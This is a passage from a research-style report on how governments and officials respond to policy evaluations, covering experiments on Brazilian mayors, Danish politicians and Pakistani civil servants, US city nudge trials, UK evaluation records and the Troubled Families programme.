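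The two experiments produced different results on whether policymakers give more weight to good news. Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers responded more strongly to results above their expectations than to results below them, which would leave them too optimistic about programmes in general. In Brazil the difference was only 0.02, on a weight of about 0.31. But its standard error was 0.07, so good news could have counted for almost 50% more than bad news without the researchers detecting it. The results may also differ because people at an evaluation workshop may work on the kind of programme in question and want it to succeed, while few mayors have much stake in someone else's preschool trial. If this explains the difference, the bias should be worst among officials who have already backed a policy, and they are usually the ones who receive its evaluation.

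Officials also have trouble accounting for the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government officials how much they would value programmes that differed in features such as how many people they helped. A programme that does the same good for twice as many people should be worth about twice as much, but the officials' valuations rose by far less. The valuations became more sensitive to impact when the researchers showed two programmes side by side or converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. These changes presented essentially the same information, which suggests that the officials had struggled with the arithmetic rather than dismissed the evidence.

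### When the numbers contradict a political view

Motivated reasoning means interpreting information so that it supports a conclusion one already prefers. Unlike neglect of uncertainty, it produces errors in a predictable political direction. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) looked for motivated reasoning among elected politicians in Denmark, where parties have long argued over whether public or private providers should run local services.

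Their survey experiments drew responses from 954 Danish politicians. In one, the politicians saw figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better, a question with a correct answer regardless of their politics. Some saw neutral labels for the schools, while others saw similar figures with one school labelled public and the other private. Politicians who preferred private provision were more likely to misread figures that favoured the public school, and those who preferred public provision were more likely to misread figures that favoured the private one. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern in all three cases the researchers tried, and largely the same results among ordinary voters.

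Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of Baekgaard's team, report in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that politicians who received more evidence relied more on their existing attitudes. The team had expected that a politician could explain away one awkward table but would give in at some point as the tables accumulated. Dahlmann and Petersen still think that evidence wins in the end, because few Danish politicians could deny something unambiguous, such as global warming, for years and stay credible. Their view resembles Weiss's idea of gradual influence, but a survey that takes minutes can't test it.

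Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found that unelected professionals make similar mistakes. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), they tested staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, both explicitly committed to evidence. The staff had to interpret a table of results, which was about a skin cream for some and the effect of a minimum wage for others.

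The raw counts in such tables mislead. Suppose that 220 of 300 patients who used a cream improved, as did 110 of 130 who did not use it. Twice as many users improved, but the rate was 73% for users and 85% for the rest, so the cream looks harmful. People tend to stop at the raw counts if they like the conclusion these suggest, and have a reason to work out the percentages if they dislike it. The staff made more errors when the table was about the minimum wage, and those errors were in line with their political views. Discussion with colleagues reduced some of the biases the researchers tested.

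Hjort and colleagues, by contrast, looked for confirmation bias in Brazil and found none. If anything, officials gave slightly less weight to results that reinforced their first guess. This contradicts the Danish result less than it seems to. Hjort and colleagues counted a result as confirming when an official whose guess was above the median saw a number higher than that guess, or one whose guess was below the median saw a lower number. A mayor who guesses 0.5 instead of 0.3 for a preschool programme has no public position to defend and no voters to disappoint, unlike a Danish politician who has campaigned for private schools. The tasks also differed. The Brazilian officials received a single figure, which left little to misread.

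The Danish and development-staff experiments are more convincing on the role of politics than any comparison between countries, because each varied the topic or the label within one group of people. They are less convincing on how much harm the misreading does, because nobody lost anything by giving a wrong answer, and some politicians may have read the table correctly but answered to show loyalty. In some surveys of American voters, small payments for correct answers have narrowed the gap between the answers of the parties' supporters. An official with a budget to spend and an auditor to face might read more carefully, but would also have more reason to want a particular answer.

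### From a changed belief to a changed policy

An official can learn from a result and still not act on it, like the minister in the worked example. Researchers who measured only her beliefs would have counted her case as a success.

For their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues therefore measured what municipalities did. They chose tax reminder letters, which had been effective in earlier trials. In Peru, for example, a plain reminder raised compliance by 10%, and one that also mentioned that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on this research and did not invite 937 others. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached at least one official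 in 81% of them.

About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. A mayor's attendance raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from about zero to 21, although many people have since cited it as proof that evidence changes policy. The experiment is still probably the best single one on the subject. The 10.3-point figure applies only to mayors who attended. Being invited raised adoption by roughly 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

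It is also uncertain what the mayors responded to. Some may have acted only because they learned that reminder letters exist, and others might have followed the same speaker's recommendation even without research behind it. But the researchers found that both mayors and tax officials still had more accurate beliefs about the letters more than a year later, so some of the content had spread within the town hall. They found no increase in the use of financial incentives for paying on time, another common tax policy, which counts against the idea that the session merely got mayors thinking about tax.

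Reminder letters are cheap, few people object to them and they bring in money that the mayor can spend. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons and warn that a costlier or more sensitive policy might not spread so readily. An early-childhood programme would have been a harder test, because even a mayor convinced that it works has to pay for it out of a fixed budget. It is also slightly surprising that a 45-minute conference session had this much effect when the research was already public. The researchers suggest that officials don't know where to look, face a language barrier and find academic papers hard to interpret. These obstacles alone may explain why some evidence goes unused.

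Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested a much more intensive treatment in Pakistan. Their participants, whom they call "deputy ministers", were actually about 200 new civil servants in training for senior posts. The government had selected them from some 15,000 candidates by competitive examination. A lottery assigned each participant either *Mastering 'Metrics*, which explains how economists separate causes from correlations, or a self-help book, which served as a placebo. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words on their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed it in a workshop.

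Six months after receiving the books, the officials chose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building computer labs in schools, a decision that officials of similar rank faced at the time. They then read a summary of a randomised study in which childhood deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and chose again. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% among those with the econometrics training, while officials in the placebo group hardly reacted. The increase came from trained officials who had expected an effect below 13%, which is consistent with their responding to the study's estimate.

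The training also changed what officials said they would pay for different kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | From their own money | From public funds |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial | about $6–13 more | about $5,000–8,500 more |
| Data showing only a correlation | about $6 less | about $200–350 less |
| Advice from senior officials | no clear change | no clear change |

These officials had just taken a compulsory course, worth 5% of their graduation requirements, which taught them that randomised trials are the ideal, so they could easily guess which answer it favoured. To guard against this, Mehmood and colleagues told everyone that they recommended the computer labs. An official who wanted to please them would therefore have moved towards the labs rather than away from them. The trained group also scored higher in the academy's own assessments, which the research team had not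 requested, by about 0.8 standard deviations in research methods and 0.5 in public policy.

A more serious weakness is that the officials saw a trial result for deworming and nothing comparable for computer labs. The summary also gave single figures with no margin of error, although researchers have argued for years about how large the long-run benefits of mass deworming are. Officials who had fully absorbed the book might have asked for a confidence interval before changing their minds. The training clearly made officials more responsive to a trial result, but it is less clear that it made them better at judging one.

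In their conference slides *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that about a year after the training, the trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much money for them. The training did not increase recommended funding for policies on which the officials had received no trial evidence. These were recommendations, not final decisions, but they appeared in official records and officials could be held to them. The researchers had also collected data on 230 tax officers for a second experiment, on whether the training increased tax collection, but had not yet analysed it as of January 2023.

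The untrained officials in Brazil moved their beliefs a third of the way towards a result, while those in Pakistan barely moved theirs. Neither study explains the difference. The Pakistani question was harder, since it concerned earnings two decades later rather than children's test scores, and the officials may not have paid attention to one summary in the middle of a long survey. It would be unwise to apply either figure to ministers in other countries.

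### Stories and expert information about AI

Evidence can't change anyone's mind in an office unless someone there opens it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each email told a story, gave expert information or, for comparison, only described the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the emails framed AI as an issue of technological competition or of ethics. They recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

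Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. They chose AI as the topic partly because it is a technical field, where one might expect expertise to have an advantage. Both kinds of email were more effective in states with more professional legislatures and in states that had done less on AI.

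The percentages are relative increases, so the absolute differences may be small. If 5 in 100 offices had responded to the comparison email, for instance, the rates would be 6.4 in 100 for expert information and 6.7 in 100 for stories. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and an aide may well have made it. The experiment shows that a story can draw attention to a technical subject about as well as facts can. It does not test whether legislators remember the story better, believe it more or vote differently because of it.

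This is mildly encouraging for an evaluation body, because the expert information it normally produces did better than a plain introduction. It also means a lobbyist or campaigner with one vivid case and no data can compete for the same attention on equal terms. The evaluator could tell stories too, but a single striking incident is weak evidence of how often something happens, and officials already pay too little attention to sample size.

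The competition and ethics versions did equally well. The researchers' LSE blog post, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that this held regardless of political party. However, Schiff and Schiff date the experiment to late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few state legislators had a position on AI to defend and far fewer companies were lobbying them about it.

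### AI evidence, elections and the news

The experiments suggest that officials learn from evidence when a policy costs little and nobody has taken sides, but interpret it according to their existing views when it concerns a party dispute. The second finding has better support, because the researchers changed the political content and kept the numbers comparable. The first rests largely on one tax policy in one country, and no experiment has varied both the cost and the partisanship of a single policy.

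Politicians could treat an AI safety evaluation as either partisan or nonpartisan. A finding that a model helps attackers has no obvious link to a party, and a legislator might respond to it much as a Brazilian mayor responded to the research on tax letters. But an issue can become partisan later. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies of AI laws. It starts from the observation that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, but that later events put this in doubt. If AI regulation does become partisan, the Danish result implies that sending politicians more test reports could harden their positions. That would be another reason to decide in advance how to interpret a test.

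None of the experiments described here gave officials the result of an AI safety evaluation. Schiff and Schiff came closest, but their emails were about AI policy in general. More recent work with officials has had other aims. Schiff's study of polarisation surveyed legislators but didn't test how they respond to evidence of risk, and *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) is a randomised trial, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, of an online course meant to reduce officials' cognitive biases. So any claim about how a minister would react to a failed safety test is an extrapolation from experiments on preschools, tax letters and school satisfaction.

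Almost no experiments have directly tested the effect of election pressure either. The Brazilian data offer a hint, because mayors in their second consecutive term cannot seek immediate re-election. If the need for votes made mayors neglect evidence, second-term mayors should have shown more interest in it. They bid no more for research findings than first-term mayors, were no more likely to attend the session on tax letters, and did not clearly differ in whether they adopted the letters. But only about 16% of the mayors in the tax experiment were in a second term, so roughly 60 of them attended the session, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

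The timing also made it easy for the mayors to act on the evidence. They heard about reminder letters just before the start of a four-year term, and the interviewers finished their calls well before the next election. The experiment therefore did not test how politicians respond to a finding that would embarrass the government six weeks before polling day. Tax reminders also did not force mayors to choose between a good result now and a better one after they had left office.

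None of these researchers varied the political pressure on officials, although doing so would not be difficult. A researcher could give officials the same evaluation and tell a random half that a newspaper will run the story tomorrow, or that the minister has already promised a launch date. Experiments on live decisions are also possible. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on proposals they were considering. Governments would probably be reluctant to allow such a study on a decision that mattered to them, so most of what is known about evidence under pressure comes from records of how governments used it.

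## Records and surveys of what happens to government evaluations

Governments like to publicise the evaluations they acted on, but a count of these means little without the total number of evaluations. Ten would be an excellent record out of twelve and a poor one out of two hundred. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, obtained the total for one organisation by following its trials whether or not they had worked.

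### Tested letters in 30 US cities

The organisation was the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that tests small changes in how governments communicate with the public. Between 2015 and 2019 it helped 30 US cities run 73 randomised trials of letters, postcards, emails and similar messages. In one trial, a city sent some people with overdue traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid within three months. Across the trials, the new versions raised the city's target outcome by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

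Conditions were very favourable for using the evidence. The changes cost little, city staff had helped to design them, and the city had dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began. City leaders received a short, non-technical report. From March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking each department what it had sent out since its trial, and they got answers for all 73 trials. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had later used at least one of the tested versions.

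The cities adopted a tested change in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. Another 27 trials began but collapsed for logistical or bureaucratic reasons, so the adoption rate among all trials started was about 20%.

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the changes that had no benefit or did harm, 25% of those with an apparent benefit that might have been due to chance, and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit (one that chance alone would rarely produce). The size of the effect mattered a little more. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, though with so few trials this difference could also be due to chance.

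The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email. When a trial changed the wording of an existing communication, cities adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When a trial introduced a new communication, they adopted it in 6 of 52 (12%). The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge-unit staff, to predict the results. On average, they expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

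The overall figures hide how well cities used the evidence when they already had a letter to improve. The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Adopted after a significant benefit | Adopted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Existing communication | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New communication | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Cities that tested changes to a letter they already sent adopted nearly every proven improvement and about half of the unproven ones. Cities that created new communications for the trial dropped almost all of them, including two that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

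DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a routine and staff to send it, so better wording can go out with the next batch. Nobody has the job of sending a letter that existed only for a trial. The gap was nearly the same for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper ones. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so it doesn't just reflect differences in how well cities are run. When cities didn't adopt a new communication, they sent nothing at all rather than a different version. If the same holds for AI, a safety finding will have more influence where officials already run a regular check on new models than where they would have to create a response, although reminder letters are a very different case.

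The researchers estimate that adopting every change with a positive measured effect would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The changes the cities actually adopted achieved 0.89 points, so the cities gave up about two thirds of the possible benefit. New communications account for roughly 85% of the loss. The calculation treats the best result from each trial as accurate and assumes it would last. Some of those results were probably lucky, so 2.70 is likely too high.

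The 27% is not unusual. DellaVigna and colleagues list other studies of adoption in the 2024 journal version of their paper. Of 41 innovations that the US foreign aid agency, USAID, had funded, 24% reached more than a million people. Of 633 policies that China tried regionally, 54% became national policy. These definitions of success differ too much for a meaningful ranking. The aid projects were also three times as likely to spread widely if they used an existing distribution network, perhaps partly because that was cheaper.

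### How many major UK projects plan an evaluation

The main UK counts concern an earlier step, whether a project has a proper evaluation plan at all. In *Evaluating government spending* (2021), the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, cites a review completed by the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit in December 2019. Of the government's 108 most complex and strategically significant projects, nine had robust evaluation arrangements and 77 had none. The nine accounted for £35 billion of the £432 billion total, or 8%.

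The Evaluation Task Force, rather than the auditors, did the follow-up. Its *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) covers the portfolio as it stood in 2023–24.

| | 2019 count | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 108 | 227 |
| Total cost | £432 billion | £834 billion |
| Projects with a robust plan | 8% | 34% |
| Share of cost with a robust plan | 8% | 45% |
| Projects that showed no plan | 71% | 37% |

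The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement. According to the Evaluation Task Force, the 8% in 2019 was the share of spending with good plans for an impact evaluation, which tests whether a project caused the intended change. In the 2025 review, 31% of projects had a robust impact evaluation plan. The review gives the cost of these projects as £307 billion in a table and £370 billion in the note beneath it, so the share of spending comparable to the 8% is either 37% or 44%. Either would be a large improvement in about five years.

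Projects whose impact plans had failed a first assessment in 2023 could submit new ones until December 2024. The Evaluation Task Force marked the plans itself, and the government had said it would judge the Task Force's performance before deciding whether to keep funding it. The Task Force therefore had a greater stake in the result than an outside auditor would have had, though this doesn't show that it marked generously.

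Coverage also varied widely by type of project. About 68% of infrastructure and construction projects had robust plans, compared with 2% of military projects (one of 44). Only 17% of all projects had a robust plan for judging value for money. Some project teams said senior staff saw evaluation as a "luxury" when they faced immediate delivery pressures.

A good plan can still produce a weak evaluation, though the evidence on this is older. The National Audit Office's *Evaluation in government* (2013) found that only 70 of 305 government evaluations from 2006 to 2012 contained data on cost-effectiveness. The auditors also reviewed 34 evaluations and found that 14 gave sufficient evidence of the policy's impact. The other 20 did not reliably show whether the policy had worked, so a minister who set one aside was not necessarily ignoring evidence.

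Departments spent little on evaluation. The National Audit Office estimated that the 16 main departments signed outside contracts for evaluation worth at least £84 million in 2019–20, or about a penny for every £100 of the government's £885 billion total spending. This excludes work by the departments' own staff. Twelve of the 16 had no readily available estimate of their spending on outside evaluations.

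By May 2026 the portfolio had 213 projects with a total cost of £996 billion. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) says that major projects must now publish their business cases, including their evaluation plans, and that the officials in charge report on evaluation every quarter. The report does not update the 34% figure. The next full review is due by March 2028, so for now the government can show that it has tightened the rules but not that more projects follow them.

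These counts also do not cover the decisions made after evaluations. The National Audit Office, like the GAO in its review of US agencies, did not examine how departments had used evidence in individual cases. It did find examples of departments that had changed a programme after an evaluation, but the details were not available outside the department concerned.

Cancelled studies, such as those lost in the 2025 cuts at the US Institute of Education Sciences, also make it harder to measure how governments use evaluations. Counts of ignored findings leave out evaluations that were cancelled before they produced any. If an agency cancels the studies most likely to embarrass it, the share of its completed evaluations that it acts on may rise.

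### Research that departments could not list

Sedley (2016), in *Missing Evidence*, tried to find out how much research the UK government commissions from outsiders and how much of it the public sees. His inquiry sent freedom of information requests to all 24 ministerial departments and two agencies, asking for a list of every study from July 2013 to July 2015 with its publication date. Four departments and both agencies supplied full lists. Ten departments, by Sedley's count, replied that finding the information would cost too much. The Ministry of Defence's research arm, which has about 1,000 studies running in any year, said it could need up to 160 working days.

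The figure of four out of 24 is slightly harsh, because three of the departments, including the Scotland and Wales Offices, had commissioned no research in the period. Four more said they did not hold the information, and several others pointed to public databases, although some would not say whether these were complete. Even so, the government could not produce the total needed to calculate a publication rate. Suppose a department has commissioned 100 studies, has records of 60 and has published 57 of those. It can truthfully claim to have published 95% of the studies it knows about, even though it has published only 57% of those it commissioned.

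Because there was no total, Sedley examined nine cases, most of which the press had already reported. In 2013 the environment department, Defra, received a review of research on food banks. A steering committee from three departments approved it in June, and Defra published it eight months later. In the meantime, a welfare minister argued that more people were using food banks because there were more food banks. The review pointed instead to sudden financial crises, often linked to changes in benefits. In another case, the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that Downing Street was holding back an analysis of whether immigration put British workers out of jobs. Downing Street sources said the analysis wasn't finished. The Home Office published it two days after the broadcast.

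Fiona Fox, who ran the Science Media Centre, told the inquiry that a report could be late for reasons unrelated to its main findings. Every announcement needed a slot on the "Grid", the weekly timetable controlled by the prime minister's advisers. According to Fox, a 200-page report on mental health was delayed because two pages linked depression to the recession and the prime minister's office was planning a major speech on the economy.

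Nine well-known cases are not enough to estimate how often delay happens. Sedley thought that most external studies probably came out without undue delay. He found no recent case of indefinite suppression, but an inquiry is unlikely to find a suppressed study in a department that cannot list its studies. He called research known only to the officials who commissioned it "ghost research", because the knowledge disappears when they change jobs.

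The government soon made political use of the finding. In Hansard's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017), Lord Young of Cookham, replying for the government in the House of Lords, quoted Sedley on the absence of suppression and said that the problem was delay. He reported the conclusion correctly, but Sedley had also written that delay could do as much damage as suppression, because it deprives Parliament and the press of the evidence while they can still influence a policy.

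Sedley recommended a single public register of all research that the government commissions from outsiders. The UK now has something close to this for evaluations in the Evaluation Task Force's public Evaluation Registry, where Treasury rules require projects and programmes to record their plans and results. A register that includes planned studies is much more useful than a list of publications, because outsiders can see when a study was due and ask where it is. They still cannot use it to find studies that officials never entered. In its 2026 progress report, the Task Force marks the registry as complete but does not say how many entries it has or estimate how many evaluations are missing.

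The economist Jonathan Portes warned the inquiry that stricter publication rules would lead ministers to commission less independent research. Sedley replied that the departments with registers were among the most active in research. This is only weak evidence against Portes's warning, because departments that do a lot of research have more need of a register.

### Why a result goes unused

A gap in the record can mean that a minister suppressed a finding, that the official who understood it left, or that it arrived a month late. Sedley could not always tell which had happened, even after studying a case closely. In 2012 the government began a pilot that let patients register with a family doctor outside their own area. Only 43 of 345 eligible practices took part, and 15 of those registered no out-of-area patients. The final evaluation came out in March 2014, in the same week as a new national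 contract that extended the choice to everyone. Sedley could not determine whether slow peer review, revisions, ministerial pressure or inertia had delayed it.

Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, who contributed to the inquiry, wrote in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* that Sedley began the inquiry suspecting a conspiracy and found disorganisation. The Freedom of Information replies support her, but the two explanations are compatible. Poor records make it easy to delay an awkward report, because few people know that it exists.

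Officials also disagree about who is at fault. The National Audit Office surveyed the chief analysts and the heads of the policy profession in 16 departments. Analysts most often blamed policymakers for not understanding evaluations and senior policy colleagues for not asking for them (the latter was cited by seven of the 16). Policy heads most often said that evidence was not available when they needed it and that analysts had too little time to explain it. Six of the 16 analysts admitted that they could publish on time only in some or a limited number of cases. Both groups may be right, since analysts have little reason to hurry if policymakers don't ask for evaluations, and policymakers stop waiting for evaluations that often arrive late.

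The US city trials offer better evidence on causes, because the researchers could compare many cases. Cities adopted the results of 33% of trials when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when all of those staff had left. The difference is consistent with staff turnover mattering, though it was not quite statistically significant. DellaVigna and colleagues also surveyed officials about 25 trials whose promising results the cities had not adopted, along with 45 officials from elsewhere. Both groups said that priority from decision-makers would help most, and that stronger evidence and reminders would help least. One respondent said that when a manager doesn't expect evaluation work, it "falls off their priority list".

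"Inertia" can therefore have political causes, since what a department neglects depends partly on what its leaders want. These trials were also less likely than usual to reveal political influence, because cities had ruled out politically difficult changes before testing anything. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) argues that policymakers pursue several aims at once, so they may reasonably reject the option with the best causal evidence if it does badly on another aim. A city that dropped a successful letter because it upset residents would look the same as one that forgot to send it.

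Adoption counts can also include changes that the evidence did not influence. Cities adopted 10 changes that had shown no significant benefit, perhaps because staff preferred the clearer wording. The counts also miss much of the conceptual use that Weiss thought was more common. One city tested text reminders for a type of court hearing and then stopped sending them, which the researchers recorded as a failure to adopt. But the same department now sends similarly worded texts about citations. When DellaVigna and colleagues also counted such borrowing, and cities that later ran their own trials, adoption was more closely related to the size of the measured effect. They treat this result as exploratory because it relies on what city staff chose to mention.

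## Case histories from health, social and drugs policy

Adoption counts can show how often governments used evaluation results, but they seldom explain why a particular result went unused. Tracing an evaluation from the promise that preceded it to the decision that followed helps explain this. Three of the cases here are British: a programme for troubled families, a fund for cancer drugs and a dispute over cannabis. The fourth is a Mexican cash-transfer programme.

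All four cases became well known because something went visibly wrong or, in Mexico, unusually well for a while. Auditors, parliamentary committees and academics then documented them in detail. The cases can therefore show how a failure happens, and sometimes who knew what and when, but not how often it happens, because people rarely write case histories of evaluations that arrive on time and lead to small budget changes.

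### Troubled Families and the 99% success rate

After riots in parts of England in August 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to "turn around" the lives of the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015, the year of the next general election. The government set aside £448 million for the Troubled Families programme, which began in April 2012.

The programme's target number of families was unreliable from the start. According to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), it came from a 2001 to 2004 survey of families with problems such as poor housing, low income and ill health. The survey's list of disadvantages did not include crime, antisocial behaviour or truancy, the problems the programme set out to reduce. The Department for Communities and Local Government nevertheless gave each of 152 councils a share of the total to find and turn around.

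Councils could claim up to £4,000 per family, partly for taking the family on and partly for results. A family counted as turned around if an adult left out-of-work benefits for continuous employment. It also counted if it met whichever of these tests applied to it: each child had fewer than three exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over three school terms, antisocial behaviour had fallen by 60% in six months, and youth offending had fallen by a third in six months. Councils did not have to show that the improvement lasted. The department checked 2,367 claims and found 115 invalid, about 5%, so most councils seem to have followed the rules.

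In March 2015, two months before the election, the UK government's *More than 105,000 troubled families turned around* (2015) announced an estimated saving of £1.2 billion. Cameron repeated the figure in a June speech and said that almost all of the families had now been turned around. Full Fact's *£1.2 billion saved?* (2015) quotes and questions the speech. The final count was 116,654 out of 117,910, or 99%. The government acknowledged in a note to one announcement that these counts were not official statistics. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) was working on part of the official evaluation when its *A troubling attitude to statistics* called the March headline untrue, because nobody yet knew whether the programme had saved anything.

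That evaluation had begun in January 2013, when the department hired a consortium led by the consultancy Ecorys. Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016) report its results in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*. The researchers used national records to follow 15,482 adults and 13,946 children for up to 18 months after joining the programme, and compared them with people from families that councils had identified as likely to qualify but that had not yet started. The two groups were very different at first. A year before joining, 57% of the programme families had an adult on out-of-work benefits, compared with 28% of the others. The researchers therefore matched people with similar histories and characteristics before comparing their outcomes.

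Day and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a significant effect on work, benefits, crime or child welfare. Eighteen months after the start, 45.3% of adults in both matched groups were claiming out-of-work benefits. In the programme group 40.7% had a job, against 43.6% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate survey of 495 families in the programme and 314 families about to start it also found almost no effects, although programme families were more likely to say they were managing financially, felt in control of their lives and had put their worst problems behind them.

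### Why the two measures differed

Both results could be correct, because the payment scheme counted every family that improved, while the evaluation estimated how many more improved than would have anyway. Many families' troubles come and go. Some councils told the researchers that families who had qualified on paper no longer did by the time a worker contacted them, because a parent had moved towards work or a child had gone back to school.

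As a rough illustration of how far this could inflate a count, suppose that a family with no help has a 30% chance of meeting the payment test in any six-month period. Over three years, its chance of meeting the test at least once is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, if the six periods are independent. A council that changed nothing could then claim for nearly nine families in ten. The department cut payments by a sixth to allow for improvements that would have happened anyway, but Day and colleagues point out that this took no account of natural ups and downs. A government pilot on reoffending had avoided the problem by paying only when results were significantly better than in a comparison group.

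The 99% was also a share of the department's quota rather than of all the families councils worked with. The department encouraged councils to exceed the quota in case some families did not improve. By December 2014 they had worked with 129,124 families, and 116,654 successes would be about 90% of that number. This is still a high rate, but neither percentage measures the programme's effect.

The evaluation had weaknesses too. The quality of councils' data varied, and the researchers counted anyone they could not find in the employment records as having no job. The results for school attendance and youth offending were inconclusive. Some councils chose families that seemed close to a crisis, which national records do not capture. The matched comparison group may therefore have had better prospects, making the programme look less effective than it was. The survey partly avoids this problem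 because its comparison families had also been accepted for the programme, but about 70% of the families already on it were still receiving help when interviewed. Day and colleagues say that the records alone cannot prove that the programme had no effect. They also argue that a successful programme would normally have produced some early movement towards work, and they found none.

### The late report

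The dates matter for judging what ministers ignored and what they did not yet know.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | The evaluation begins |
| June 2013 | The Treasury announces an expansion to 400,000 more families |
| March and June 2015 | Ministers claim that the programme has succeeded |
| April 2015 | The expanded programme begins |
| Late summer 2015 | The department starts to receive interim findings on impact |
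| End of 2015 | Planned publication date passes |
| August 2016 | The BBC reports on a leaked version |
| 4 October 2016 | The evaluators finalise the overall report |
| 5 October 2016 | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asks for it |
| 17 October 2016 | The department publishes it |
| 19 October 2016 | The committee questions officials |

Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, complained to the House of Commons that six reports totalling 800 pages had come out at 6pm, less than two days before the hearing (Parallel Parliament, *Points of Order Debate*, 2016). At the hearing, she said the department had first expected the evaluation in early 2014.

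In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Melanie Dawes, the department's most senior official, denied that anyone had suppressed the work. She said the department had found serious problems in NIESR's analysis, including its handling of data from three councils, and had asked a Cambridge academic, Anna Vignoles, to review it. The department published the work within a week of receiving the final proofs on 10 October, instead of the usual 12 weeks. Dawes said ministers chose the publication date but had no part in the content. Louise Casey, who had run the programme, told the committee she did not believe the finding of no impact.

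The data problems were real, since the evaluators describe them at length. But a department has more reason to look for such problems when a result is unwelcome, and nobody can say whether this department would have spent a year checking a favourable finding. An unnamed civil servant told the BBC that a positive report would already have been published.

The delay did not affect the largest decision (step 5), because the Treasury expanded the programme only five months after the evaluators started, before step 2 had produced any result. If Dawes's dates are right, ministers also did not have the negative findings when they claimed success in 2015. They mistakenly treated a count designed to work out payments to councils as a measure of what the programme had achieved. Step 3 then turned into a dispute about method, and step 4 was most of a year late.

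A parliamentary committee criticised the Troubled Families programme for its focus on short-term results and for delay, according to Public Sector Executive's *Misleading to claim Troubled Families programme worked* (2016). Civil Service World's *Troubled Families* reports that the government's formal response promised a review of payment by results, more checks on councils and an evaluation that would follow families for up to five years after they received help.

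### What the second phase found

The expanded programme had £920 million for 2015 to 2020. In the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019), the renamed department reported several statistically significant differences between programme families and a matched comparison group:

| Outcome | Programme group | Comparison group |
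|---|---|---|
| Children in care, 19–24 months after joining | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Adults sentenced to custody within 24 months | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Juveniles sentenced to custody within 24 months | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Juveniles convicted within 24 months | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Adults claiming Jobseeker's Allowance, 19–24 months after joining | 9.3% | 10.5% |

The ministry correctly described the first result as a 32% difference, which amounts to eight fewer children in care per 1,000. Care is so expensive that even a small reduction can pay for much of a programme. The ministry estimated that each pound spent produced £2.28 of benefits to society. It also gave a figure of £1.94, which excluded the effect on Jobseeker's Allowance because it had found no clear effect on employment. The estimated benefit to public budgets was lower, at £1.51 per pound, and not all of that would be money a council could spend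 elsewhere.

The second evaluation also relied on matching, and some comparison families may have received similar help. It had no results yet for school absence, one of the programme's original targets. Civil Service World reported that Casey said the findings proved the government had been "absolutely right" to back the programme. The findings make the basic approach look more promising than it did in 2016, but they don't support the claims of 2015, because the effects were much smaller than a 99% success rate suggests and came from a programme with different entry rules and payments. The first evaluation had followed families for 18 months at most, so it could not have detected later benefits, and closing the programme in 2016 because of that evaluation might have been a mistake.

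The UK government continued to count every improvement. *Supporting families whole family working informing future system reform*, its last annual report under the programme's later name, counts 858,179 "successful family outcomes" from April 2012 to March 2025.

### The Cancer Drugs Fund

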